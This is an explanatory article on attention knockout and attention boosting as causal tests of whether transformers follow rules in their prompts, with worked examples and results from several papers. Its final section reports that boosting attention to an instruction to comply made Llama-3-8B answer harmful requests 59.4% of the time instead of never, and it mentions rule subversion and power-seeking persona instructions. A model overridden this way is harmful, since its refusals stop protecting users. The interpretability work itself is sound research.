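# Attention ablation as a causal test of whether a transformer follows a rule in its prompt

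## In-prompt rules and the question the test asks

Attention ablation is an experiment on transformers, the neural networks that underlie current language models. A researcher blocks the model's attention to chosen words in a prompt, without changing the text, and measures how the answer changes. The method can check whether an answer depends on an in-prompt rule, which is a conditional instruction or implication written into the prompt, such as "If the customer asks for a refund, reply with the form."

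A model may also have learned a rule in training, or may have to infer one from examples in the prompt. The rule's location seems to affect how models generalise. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, transformers trained on controlled stimuli mostly used compact rules when generalising from their weights, but mostly compared new cases with the examples when generalising from the prompt. Transformers pretrained on natural language, especially the larger ones, used the prompt in a much more rule-like way. A finding about a rule learned in training therefore does not necessarily apply to a rule in the prompt.

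This prompt is the example from here on: "If the light is red, say dog. If the light is green, say cat. The light is red. Answer:". It contains two rules and a fact. The "if" part of a rule is its condition, or antecedent, and the "then" part is its consequent. A rule is satisfied when the facts in the prompt make its condition true, so the rule about the red light is satisfied and "dog" is the satisfied consequent. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes this idea by treating a rule as an implication α ⇒ β, which is applicable when the current state, the set of things established so far, contains everything in α.

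### How a transformer reads the prompt

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that runs through all the layers. Every token position has one running vector, and each layer adds its output to it. At the last position of the prompt, called the answer position (here the colon after "Answer"), the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

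Each layer of a standard transformer has a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately, and attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another. So the word "dog" in the first sentence can influence the output after "Answer:" only through attention.

An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The product of the query at position i and the key at position j is a score for how strongly i should read from j. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

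αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values and writes the result into the residual stream at position i. In a causal model, the sum runs only over positions up to i (*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025). This restriction, called the causal mask, means that a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

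The fact comes after both rules, so the mask prevents the vector at "dog" from containing any information about the colour of the light. If the model does test the condition, it has to combine the rule and the fact at the third sentence or later.

An attention edge is the link through which one position reads from another in one head of one layer. Researchers usually cut an edge with attention knockout, which sets its score to minus infinity so that its weight becomes zero.

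### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

If a rule has two possible consequents, a model that ignored the condition and picked one of them, such as "dog", would be right half the time. The same applies to robot-control models that act on camera images and written instructions. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), each task had a condition with two values, such as placing a spoon on the far or the near side of a towel, and each value applied in half of the episodes. A model that ignored the instruction would still match it in 50% of its successful episodes.

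Accuracy far above chance also doesn't show that a model follows the rules in its prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using problems much like the dog and cat prompt. Each input stated some facts, some if-then rules and a query, and the model had to decide whether the query followed. They first proved that BERT, an early transformer, had the capacity for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten reasoning steps. Then they trained BERT in the ordinary way on several hundred thousand problems. On new problems from the same sampling procedure, accuracy was 99.9% with no reasoning steps and 95.5% with six. When a different procedure sampled problems from the same problem space, accuracy at six steps was 57.3%.

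The correct procedure is the same for both sets of problems, so a model that had learned it should have passed on both. BERT had instead learned statistical features, such as the number of rules in a problem. Adding rules can only make more things provable, so a problem with more than 40 rules usually had the answer "true", and a model could do better than chance by counting rules. BERT has no causal mask, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on this one task, so we can infer little from their result about how today's models solve such problems. But it does show that a model can score highly without learning the correct procedure.

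The doubt remains with stronger models. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) points out that when a constraint applies, a model that always takes the cautious option scores as well as one that infers the constraint. One remedy is to remove the constraint and see whether the choice changes. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports such a comparison for ten models on 100 scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its choice correctly in 88 scenarios and gave the constraint's answer with or without the constraint in the other 12. Llama 4 Scout changed correctly in 41 and gave the constraint's answer both times in 39. The prompts imply their constraints without stating them, so these are not strictly in-prompt rules, and the comparison did not involve blocking attention. Changing the prompt can show that the answer responds to a condition, but not which tokens the model attended to in producing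 it.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence too

The words the answer position attends to don't show how much each word contributes, because what a head adds to the residual stream depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors. In an invented example, a head gives three tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the second's has length 3, the second token contributes about eleven times as much as the first.

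Real models contain heads like this. Many heads put a large share of their attention weight on the first token of the input, whatever the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends to the first token. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink tokens consistently have smaller values than other tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that the sink's value still affects the output, acting as a shared bias at every position because most positions attend to it.

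Earlier intervention studies of attention reached a similar conclusion. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight in text classifiers to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final classification. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Across four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of test documents. When only one removal changed it, that was usually the removal of the largest weight, so the weights carried some information. But ranking the inputs by gradient, a measure of how sensitive the decision is to each weight, often found a smaller set whose removal changed the decision than ranking them by attention weight did. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found very different attention distributions that gave equivalent predictions.

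These were small classifiers, most of them with recurrent encoders, and they applied a regularity learned in training, but the logic also holds for transformers. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies a method that compresses a text into a single vector, which then receives 20–60% of the attention in some middle layers of a language model. The paper treats that figure as correlational and uses knockout to test whether the attention has any effect.

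### Three ways to arrive at "dog"

At least three processes could produce the right answer to the example prompt.

Under the *rule-following* hypothesis, the model tests the condition of each rule against the fact and outputs the consequent of the rule that passes.

Under the *copying* hypothesis, the model never tests a condition and outputs a consequent that stands out, perhaps because it comes first or last or appears often. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) observed such a stage in a small transformer learning to output the value of a queried variable in a 17-line program of assignments such as "b = 8" and "q = b". For a long stretch of training, the model mostly gave the number from the first or second line, which was enough for 56% accuracy. Later it learned to trace the chain of assignments and passed 99.9%. When Wu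 and colleagues copied internal states from a run with a different number into the finished model, they found that it still used the shortcut. For many programs with the answer on the first line, the number still went straight to the final colon in an early layer. One model can evidently answer some prompts correctly by copying and others by tracing.

Larger models also copy answers from their prompts. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four worked examples before each factual question. GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time. It over-repeated answers from the last two examples more than those from the first two.

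Under the *habit* hypothesis, the model's answer comes from what it learned in training, and the rules in the prompt play no part. Zhao and colleagues also saw such a habit in GPT-3. On a balanced set of texts, it chose the label "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and its choices across labels correlated moderately with how common each word is on the web. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested habit against instruction directly by telling Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. They then counted how often a model that could solve a question picked the correct option anyway. On a school reading test, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so in 95.7% of cases, and the largest, with 27 billion, in 4.2%. But when the instruction was to double the result of an arithmetic problem, the failure rate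 on one dataset rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion.

Habit has a weaker but still measurable effect on coding agents built on recent, stronger models. All 12 model builds in *Harness-IF* (2026) scored lower on rules that oppose the models' usual behaviour than on rules in general, by 5.81 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.7, the highest scorer, got 78.6% on the opposing rules and 85.9% on rules in general.

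### What each hypothesis predicts

Attention ablation could distinguish the three because the answer depends on different tokens in each. The table lists predicted results, assuming that the model answered "dog" before the intervention and that the intervention closes every path from the blocked tokens to the answer position. The copying column describes a model that prefers whichever consequent comes first.

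| Blocked tokens | Rule following | Copying | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied consequent ("dog") | "dog" becomes much less likely | "dog" becomes much less likely, and "cat" probably replaces it | no change |
| Unsatisfied consequent ("cat") | no change | no change | no change |
| Condition of the satisfied rule ("the light is red" in the first sentence) | "dog" falls towards an even split with "cat", unless the model rules out "cat" by elimination | no change | no change |
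| Fact ("The light is red" in the third sentence) | "dog" falls towards an even split with "cat" | no change | no change, unless "red" triggers the habit |
| Unrelated span of equal length | no change | no change | no change |

A model that copies the *last* consequent would answer "cat" to this prompt, and hiding "cat" would then correct its mistake. A researcher who keeps only the prompts that the model got right would never see such errors, which is a reason to vary the order of the rules. The exception for elimination arises because the model can still read the rule about the green light. It could use the fact that the light is not green to rule out "cat" and answer "dog". A model answering from habit could also respond to the fact, because a red light has associations of its own, but "stop" would then be a more likely answer.

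The example prompt has no unrelated span, so a researcher would have to add one as a control, such as a sentence about the weather. The control is needed because a knockout disturbs the model whichever tokens it hides. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so the weight that a blocked token loses goes to the others. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) explains more generally that a knockout changes the computation but not the input, so it needs controls that block other kinds of edges in the same layers.

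The main difficulty is in the table's top row. "Dog" occurs only once in the prompt, so a model that tests the condition flawlessly and a model that copies without testing anything both need that occurrence, and both fail when it is hidden. A drop in accuracy after this ablation is evidence against habit, but it fits copying as well as rule following. The rows for the condition and the fact do separate the two, since a pure copier needs neither. An experiment that blocks only the satisfied consequent therefore provides little evidence about rule following, though it may look like the most direct test.

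Another option is to change the prompt so that both words also occur outside the rules, such as by ending it with "Answer dog or cat:". Hiding the consequent then removes the link between condition and word but leaves the word available. The new ending also gives a copying model a second "dog" to copy, which changes the result that copying predicts.

### Dependence and rule following

The ablation directly tests whether the answer depends on these tokens in this prompt. A strong effect establishes that it does, but can leave open whether the model follows the rule. That broader claim concerns what the model would do across many prompts, with other colours, other words and the rules in a different order.

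*From Copying to Composition* (2026), for example, uses a task in which the model has to construct a word form missing from the prompt out of parts that the prompt does show. The regularity lies in the examples, and the prompt contains no if-then rule. The experiment blocked one span of the prompt at a time. Blocking a single span was enough to reverse the preferred answer in both Pythia-2.8B, which copies a great deal, and Qwen3-8B, which copies little. The span that controlled the answer differed between the groups of models that these two represent. Both models depended strongly on the prompt, so the difference in how they used it showed only in which span controlled the answer.

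A model could match the full rule-following column of the table by using a shortcut. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to output what came after it. The paper also presents evidence, mostly correlational for large models, that such heads can do this for looser patterns. In the example, "red" occurs in the fact and in the first rule, and "dog" follows shortly after the first "red". A head that matched "red" with "red" and retrieved the nearby consequent would give the right answer. This shortcut would need the fact, the condition and the consequent, as rule following does, and its answer would switch to "cat" if someone changed the light to green.

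Whether matching words counts as testing the condition depends partly on the definition. For a condition as simple as "the light is red", matching the words may be all there is to test. With harder wording, the two can give different answers. In the prompt "If the light is not red, say dog. If the light is not green, say cat. The light is red. Answer:", the rules require "cat", but word matching gives "dog". This is a conflict prompt, one in which two possible sources of the answer lead to different answers, so the model's answer is some evidence of the process it used even before any attention is blocked. *Test, then Route* (2026) takes a related approach by separating the test of the condition from the choice of the answer inside the model.

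An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that the answer did not depend on the blocked word or that information about the word reached it by another route. The predictions assumed that no such route remained, but the usual knockout does not guarantee this. If a researcher cuts only the edges from the answer position to "dog", the tokens in between can still attend to "dog" in early layers and carry its information to the answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) notes that its own knockout measures the effect of the answer position's direct attention, beyond whatever arrives through such relay tokens.

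## Blocking attention in factual recall: how the procedure works

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how language models recall facts. They gave two models unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", cut chosen attention edges, and measured how much less likely the answer, "Apple", became. Later studies adopted the method.

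The factual-recall prompts contain no if-then rules. Each one names a subject ("Beats Music") and a relation ("is owned by"), and the model has to supply the answer from its weights. Blocking attention to the subject therefore removes a cue to the answer. In a rule such as "If the light is red, say dog", the prompt contains the answer, so blocking attention to "dog" removes the answer itself. The same procedure can be used on in-prompt rules, but the numerical results don't apply to them.

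### Which words the last position reads, and in which layers

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion). They took sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, and kept only those that the model completed correctly: 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They stopped the last position from attending to the subject, the other words or itself in a window of 9 consecutive layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. They repeated this with the window at every depth. They measured the relative change in the probability of the answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.32 counts as 60%.

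Hiding the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Hiding the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject, whichever came first in the sentence.

Geva and colleagues explain this order as a kind of lookup, in which the relation reaches the last position first and then helps select the right attribute from the subject's vector. Two further measurements support this explanation. In GPT-2, the answer was the top-ranked word in attention's output to the last position in at least one layer for 68.2% of the sentences, but for only 30.2% with the subject hidden and 31.5% with the other words hidden. In the layers where the answer ranked first in attention's output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the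 subject's own vector, so attention was not just passing on the subject's most prominent attribute. Both measurements depend on translating middle-layer vectors into words, which is an approximation. The knockout alone shows only that two transfers happen and in what order.

A model that tests conditions might show a similar order on the dog and cat prompt, with the colour of the light reaching the answer position before "dog" does. But a model that copies "dog" could also pick up the colour early without using it.

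### The procedure step by step

To describe a knockout, the attention formula needs one more term, a mask M:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ + Mᵢₘ), where sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Every entry of M is either 0, which changes nothing, or minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero because exp(−∞) = 0. A causal model already has minus infinity wherever j comes after i, and the knockout sets a few more entries to minus infinity.

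For the dog and cat prompt, the steps are as follows.

1. Run the model on the unchanged prompt and record the probabilities of "dog" and "cat".
2. Choose the reading positions (i), such as the final colon, and the source positions (j), such as "dog".
3. Choose the layers and heads. Geva and colleagues blocked every head in the window, since any of them could carry the information.
4. Set Mᵢⱼ to minus infinity for those edges and run the model again on the same text.
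5. Compare the probabilities, then repeat with other source positions, other windows and a control span.

Recording the probabilities of both words is important because the relative change in one doesn't show which word is now more likely. A 60% fall in the probability of "dog" could leave it as the most likely answer or put it far behind "cat".

### Where the blocked attention goes

Suppose one head at the answer position gives a weight of 0.5 to "dog", 0.2 to "cat" and 0.3 to everything else. Blocking "dog" removes its term from the softmax, which in effect divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.5. "Cat" goes from 0.2 to 0.4 and the rest from 0.3 to 0.6. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) gives the general result that a mask of minus infinity inside the softmax is equivalent to zeroing the chosen weights afterwards and rescaling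 the others to sum to 1.

| Intervention on this head | "dog" | "cat" | Elsewhere | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Knockout of "dog" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| "Dog" set to zero, no rescaling | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Whole head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The knockout has doubled the weight on the competing answer, which can change the outcome. Suppose full attention to either word would add 4 points to that word's score, and the rest of the model favours "dog" by 1 point. Before the intervention, "dog" leads by 2.2 points (2.0 + 1 − 0.8). If its weight dropped to zero and the other weights stayed the same, "dog" would still lead by 0.2. But the knockout also raises the head's contribution to "cat" from 0.8 points to 1.6, so "cat" wins by 0.6. A switch from "dog" to "cat" may therefore come partly from the extra weight on "cat" and not only from the loss of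 "dog".

This side effect grows with the weight of the blocked token. Blocking a token with weight w multiplies all the other weights by 1/(1 − w), which is about 1.05 when w is 0.05 and 10 when w is 0.9.

An alternative called value zeroing keeps the attention weights and sets the value vector of "dog" to zero. In this head it gives the same output as the third row of the table. If the researcher zeroes the value itself, no other position can read "dog" in that layer either. Geva and colleagues considered value zeroing effectively equivalent to their knockout method for blocking attention. The two methods do have the same effect on the blocked token, but only a knockout raises the weights of the other tokens.

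Value zeroing isn't neutral either, since it leaves the head with a smaller total attention weight than it has in normal operation. Which method changes the head's output less depends on the values. In the example, dropping "dog" without rescaling changes the output by half of the "dog" value. A knockout changes it by half of the difference between the "dog" value and the weighted average of the remaining values. The knockout therefore changes the output less if the "dog" value is close to that average, but can change it more if it isn't. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) likewise finds that rescaling can reduce or increase the error in a layer's output.

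Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, tried both knockout and value zeroing on π0.5, a robot-control model that plans 50 action tokens at a time. They hid the first and last of these tokens in every layer and counted successes over 250 simulated episodes. Knockout raised the success rate by 3.2 points from a baseline of 45.2%, and value zeroing raised it by 2.8, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The agreement isn't surprising, because the two tokens received only 5.4% of the attention that went to action tokens, which left little to redistribute. A researcher would have more reason to run both methods on a token that receives most of a head's attention, as "dog" does in the example.

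The problem is probably worst at the start of the prompt, where the first token is often an attention sink. Geva and colleagues found that hiding the first position substantially reduced the probability of the answer, whatever word was there. When they left it readable, the largest drop from hiding the subject was 40% instead of 60%. But when the last position could read only the first position, attention never wrote the answer. The first token apparently held little information about the answer, so some of the drop from hiding it may come from its attention weight shifting to other positions.

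Results from Mamba models fit this explanation. These models pass information along a sequence through a running state and have no softmax. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapted the procedure by rewriting each layer as a table of how strongly each token affects each later one, then setting chosen entries to zero without rescaling the others. On 672 CounterFact items that all the paper's main models answered correctly, hiding the first token did serious damage in GPT-2 but not in the Mamba models. Mamba may simply rely less on its first token, so the comparison doesn't prove that rescaling caused the damage in GPT-2.

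The first word of the dog and cat prompt, "If", belongs to the rule about the red light, so hiding that whole rule may also hide the attention sink. A neutral sentence at the beginning would avoid this.

### Deleting words and removing heads

Deleting "dog" from the text would be simpler, but it is a different experiment. The prompt would then read "If the light is red, say.", and every later token would shift one position earlier and be processed as part of a different sentence. A knockout at the answer position only stops that position from attending to "dog". It leaves the text, the token positions and the processing of earlier tokens unchanged.

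Removing a whole head, by contrast, removes too much. In the table's last row, the answer position loses "cat" and everything else along with "dog", so a changed answer couldn't be traced to any one of them. Geva and colleagues used this kind of removal to find out which parts of the network build the subject's vector. At the subject's last token, they set the output of either the attention sublayers or the perceptrons to zero for ten consecutive layers. They then measured what share of the vector's 50 top-ranked words were related to the subject. Removing early perceptrons cut this share by about 88%, and removing attention cut it by less than 30%. The result shows which component supplied the information but not which words in the prompt it came from. Another variant, uniform attention ablation, keeps the head but makes its attention weights equal.

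### How many layers to block

Blocking attention in a single layer rarely shows whether an answer depends on a word. If attention carries information about "dog" to the answer position in layer 10, that information stays in the residual stream, and a knockout in layer 15 doesn't remove it. A knockout in layer 10 alone may also fail, because attention can carry the same information in layer 11. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once because of this kind of leakage. When they blocked attention from GPT-2's last position to the relation in only one layer at a time, the probability of the answer hardly changed, but blocking larger windows of layers had a clear effect.

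Larger windows show less precisely where the information moves, and they disturb more of the network. A window of nine layers covers about a fifth of GPT-2's 48 layers, but Endy and colleagues point out that it covers 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models. The knockout seemed to impair those models unusually badly, but they behaved more like the larger ones when Endy and colleagues reduced the window. Window sizes are therefore easier to compare as a share of the network's depth than as a number of layers.

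Even a well-chosen window of layers can give an odd result. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token in Mamba-1 from drawing on itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before, and they had no explanation. The probability after a knockout comes from a network running in a way it never does in normal use.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in its protocol for robot-control models. The researchers first block a set of edges in every layer, a full knockout, to see whether the model needs the pathway at all. Then they block single layers and windows of three, five and seven layers. If the full knockout does great damage but each window does little, the information probably passes in many layers. If one narrow window does great damage, the model probably depends on those layers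 in particular. The full knockout is the more relevant test of whether an answer depends on an in-prompt rule, since windows mostly help to locate the dependence.

### Which positions to stop from reading

Geva and colleagues blocked attention only from the last position, because they wanted to know when information moves there directly. In the dog and cat prompt, if we blocked only the last position, information from "dog" could still reach the final colon through the tokens in between.

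A token right next to a word can relay that word's information. When Geva and colleagues hid all but one of the subject's tokens, the prediction usually survived if the remaining token was the subject's last, but usually lost 50–100% of its probability if the remaining token was an earlier one. The last token can attend to all the subject's other tokens, so the model gathers the subject's information there.

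In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through trees. The prompt lists each connection in the tree as a pair of tokens, and the model's weights contain the procedure for using them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the whole pair from the vector at its second token. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. They did not use attention knockout, but hiding the first token of a pair from the answer position in later layers would probably have little effect, because the vector at the second token already contains the first token's identity.

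The remedy is to block all later positions from reading the source. If no later token can read "dog" in any layer, its information cannot reach the answer. But the model must then process the rest of the prompt without the word, which is close to deleting it, so a drop in accuracy no longer shows that the answer position itself needed to read "dog". Running both versions is more informative than running either alone, because if only the wider knockout changes the answer, the model was probably relaying the information through other tokens.

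*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Its prompts contain no if-then rule. Each has one relevant image, several irrelevant ones and a multiple-choice question. The knockouts hide the irrelevant images from the answer position alone, from all text tokens, or from everything. With five irrelevant images, hiding them from the text in layers 9–17 corrected 47% of the errors they had caused and made only 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Stopping the images from exchanging information in the same layers corrected 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong. The answer position gave only about 5% of its attention to images, so Huynh and colleagues suspected that the irrelevant images caused errors by affecting how the model processed the words of the question. Their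 result supports this, and a knockout at the answer position alone would not have blocked that route.

### Prompt processing and generation

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage known as prefill, and stores the keys and values of every token. It then generates its output one token at a time, and each new token can attend to the stored ones. If the answer is a single word such as "dog", the model predicts it at the last prompt position, so the knockout has to be active during prefill. If the model writes a longer answer, or reasons before it answers, the knockout also has to apply to every token it generates, because each one could otherwise attend directly to "dog" in the prompt.

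Shi and colleagues used separate masks for the two stages. They tested π0.5 and another robot model, OpenVLA, on four sets of simulated tasks, with 200 episodes per set. The prompts contain commands, such as "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", but no if-then rules.

With π0.5, hiding the command from the action tokens during generation reduced average success only from 96.9% to 95.6%, while hiding the images reduced it to 1.0%. The small drop does not show that the robot ignores its commands, because success fell to 40.0% when Shi and colleagues left generation alone and stopped images and text from attending to each other during prefill. One possible reason is that the image tokens normally carry information from the command to the action tokens.

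The choice of source tokens also mattered. On LIBERO-10, the set with the longest tasks, hiding all text from π0.5 during generation lowered success from 93.5% to 39.0%. Hiding only the words of the command lowered it to 86.0%, while hiding only the start token and the line break lowered it to 57.5%. Much of the drop thus came from two tokens that contain no information about the task, so the drop from hiding all text doesn't measure dependence on the command alone. In OpenVLA, hiding all the text during generation reduced success to zero on every set, but that text includes a fixed template around the command, so the result doesn't show whether the model needed the command or the template.

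On LIBERO-10, π0.5 failed every time when images and text could not attend to each other during prefill. When Shi and colleagues also blocked the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose from 0% to 71.5%. The text vectors formed without the images were apparently worse than no text at all, so missing information alone does not explain the failure under the first knockout.

The combined knockout also blocked both direct routes by which the command could affect the actions. The robot still succeeded 71.5% of the time on LIBERO-10, 70.5% on a set that tests spatial relations and 46.0% on one that tests object recognition. These results seem to fit the habit hypothesis, in which the robot does whatever it learned to do in that scene. On the fourth set, which tests whether the robot can pursue different goals, success fell from 96.0% to 10.5%, about what a robot would score if it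 did the same task every time out of ten possible tasks.

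## Instruction boosting: the same test run in the opposite direction

If an answer depends on a rule in the prompt, extra attention to the rule should strengthen its effect, just as blocking attention weakens it. Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. Using a method they call InstABoost, they put an instruction at the start of the prompt, multiplied the model's attention to it by up to 20, and measured how often the output complied.

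These instructions are in the prompt but have no condition. One is to answer as if seeking power. The if-then rules appear only in the paper's theory, which gives a precise reason to expect that attention determines which rule takes effect.

### A formal model of rule selection

The theory comes from an earlier paper, *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025), which studies how added text can subvert rules in a prompt. It represents the facts established so far, called the state s, as a list of zeros and ones with one entry per proposition, and each rule α ⇒ β as a pair of such lists. A rule applies when s contains α (α ⊆ s).

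Attention then works on rows. Each rule is one row, and the state has its own row, which always applies because its condition is empty.

1. Rows that apply get an attention score of 0, and all others get −λ or lower, where λ is a large number.
2. The softmax turns the scores into weights aᵢ, so the rows that apply share nearly all the attention equally.
3. Attention adds the weighted consequents to the state, scaled by a constant μ: s̃ = s + μ Σᵢ aᵢβᵢ.
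4. Each entry of s̃ becomes 1 if it is at least 2/3 and 0 if it is at most 1/3. The paper's guarantees require that no entry falls in between.

The dog and cat prompt needs four propositions (red, green, dog, cat), and its state is (1, 0, 0, 0). The table uses λ = 10 and μ = 3.

| | No blocking | Red-light rule blocked | Green-light rule blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "if red, dog" | 0.49999 | 0 | 0.5 |
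| Weight on "if green, cat" | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Weight on the state's row | 0.49999 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| Entry for "dog" | 1.5 (becomes 1) | 0 | 1.5 (becomes 1) |
| Entry for "cat" | 0.0001 (becomes 0) | 0.0001 (becomes 0) | 0 |

Blocking the satisfied rule removes "dog". Blocking the other rule changes nothing, because that rule received almost no attention in the first place.

"Cat" does not replace "dog" in the middle column because the state's row takes up the freed attention. Without that row, the softmax would give all the attention to the green-light rule, and the model would output "cat" even though that rule's condition is false. In a language model, many other tokens could absorb the freed attention, but they aren't guaranteed to.

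A row also holds a rule's condition and consequent together, so the theory doesn't predict the effect of hiding only the condition. That is one of the ablations that can distinguish rule following from copying.

This account is idealised, because a language model spreads a rule over several tokens and many heads, and its attention scores may not fall into two distinct groups. Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only simple if-then rules.

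Their evidence from language models is indirect. Extra attention to an instruction usually made the output follow it more, and one competing method boosted attention so much that the model ignored the user's question, as the theory predicts. But both results would be likely in any model whose output depends on what it attends to. Each test prompt contained a single instruction, so the experiments could not show whether rules that apply get more attention than rules that don't.

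### What a bias does to attention

Suppose the chosen tokens hold a share w of a head's attention. Let G be the sum of exp(score) over those tokens and R the sum over all the others, so w = G / (G + R). Adding a bias b to each chosen score multiplies G by eᵇ and leaves R alone. Dividing through by G + R gives the new share:

w′ = w·eᵇ / (w·eᵇ + 1 − w)

With w = 0.2 and b = ln 4, this is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. As b goes to minus infinity, eᵇ and the share both go to zero, so a knockout is the extreme case of a negative bias.

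| Multiplier eᵇ | Bias b | Share of the chosen tokens | Share of all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (knockout) | −∞ | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | −1.39 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

InstABoost multiplies the attention weights on the instruction by M after the softmax, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that this is the same as adding b = ln M to the instruction's attention scores before the softmax. InstABoost acts in every layer and head and at every position that attends to the instruction, so it also strengthens relay routes.

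The last column shows that a boost takes attention away from everything else, the reverse of a knockout's side effect. In the formal model, this can switch off a harmless rule. Suppose the user adds "If the light is red, also say the time", and a researcher boosts only the two original rules. Before the boost, three rows apply and each consequent gets 3 × 1/3 = 1, enough to take effect. With a tenfold boost, the user's rule gets 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 and has no effect.

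A strong enough boost can also apply a rule whose condition is false. If the light is blue, neither original rule applies and the state's row should get all the attention. A bias of 12 raises both rules' scores from −10 to 2, above the state's score of 0. Each rule then gets about 47% of the attention, and the model concludes both "dog" and "cat". Guardieiro and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the bias stays below λ, but nobody knows whether a language model has such a λ or what its value would be.

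### The boosting experiments

Guardieiro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, both small models from 2024, on 15 tasks. Six tasks required an emotional tone, and four required a persona that seeks power or wealth. Two paired harmful requests with an instruction to comply. The other three covered factual questions, truthfulness and less toxic completions.

They compared InstABoost with the instruction alone and with two other attention methods. PASTA reweights attention only in selected heads. SpotLight adds a bias when the instruction's share of attention, w, falls below a target. Guardieiro and colleagues write this bias as ln(target/w). With a target of 0.5, it would raise a share of 0.2 only to 0.38, because the softmax rescales the weights. Reaching 0.5 takes a bias of ln 4, as above.

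They also tested latent steering, which changes the model's internal vectors directly and doesn't require an instruction. Most of these methods compute a direction from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, then add it to the vectors in some layers.

The table gives success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent. The last column shows the rate for the best latent method on each type of task, excluding random vectors.

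| Tasks | Instruction alone | InstABoost | PASTA | SpotLight | Best latent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 58.5 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 88.0 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 52.7 |
| Harmful requests | 0 | 59.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 66.2 |
| Factual questions and truthfulness | 62.5 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 59.0 |
| Less toxic completions | 64.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 |

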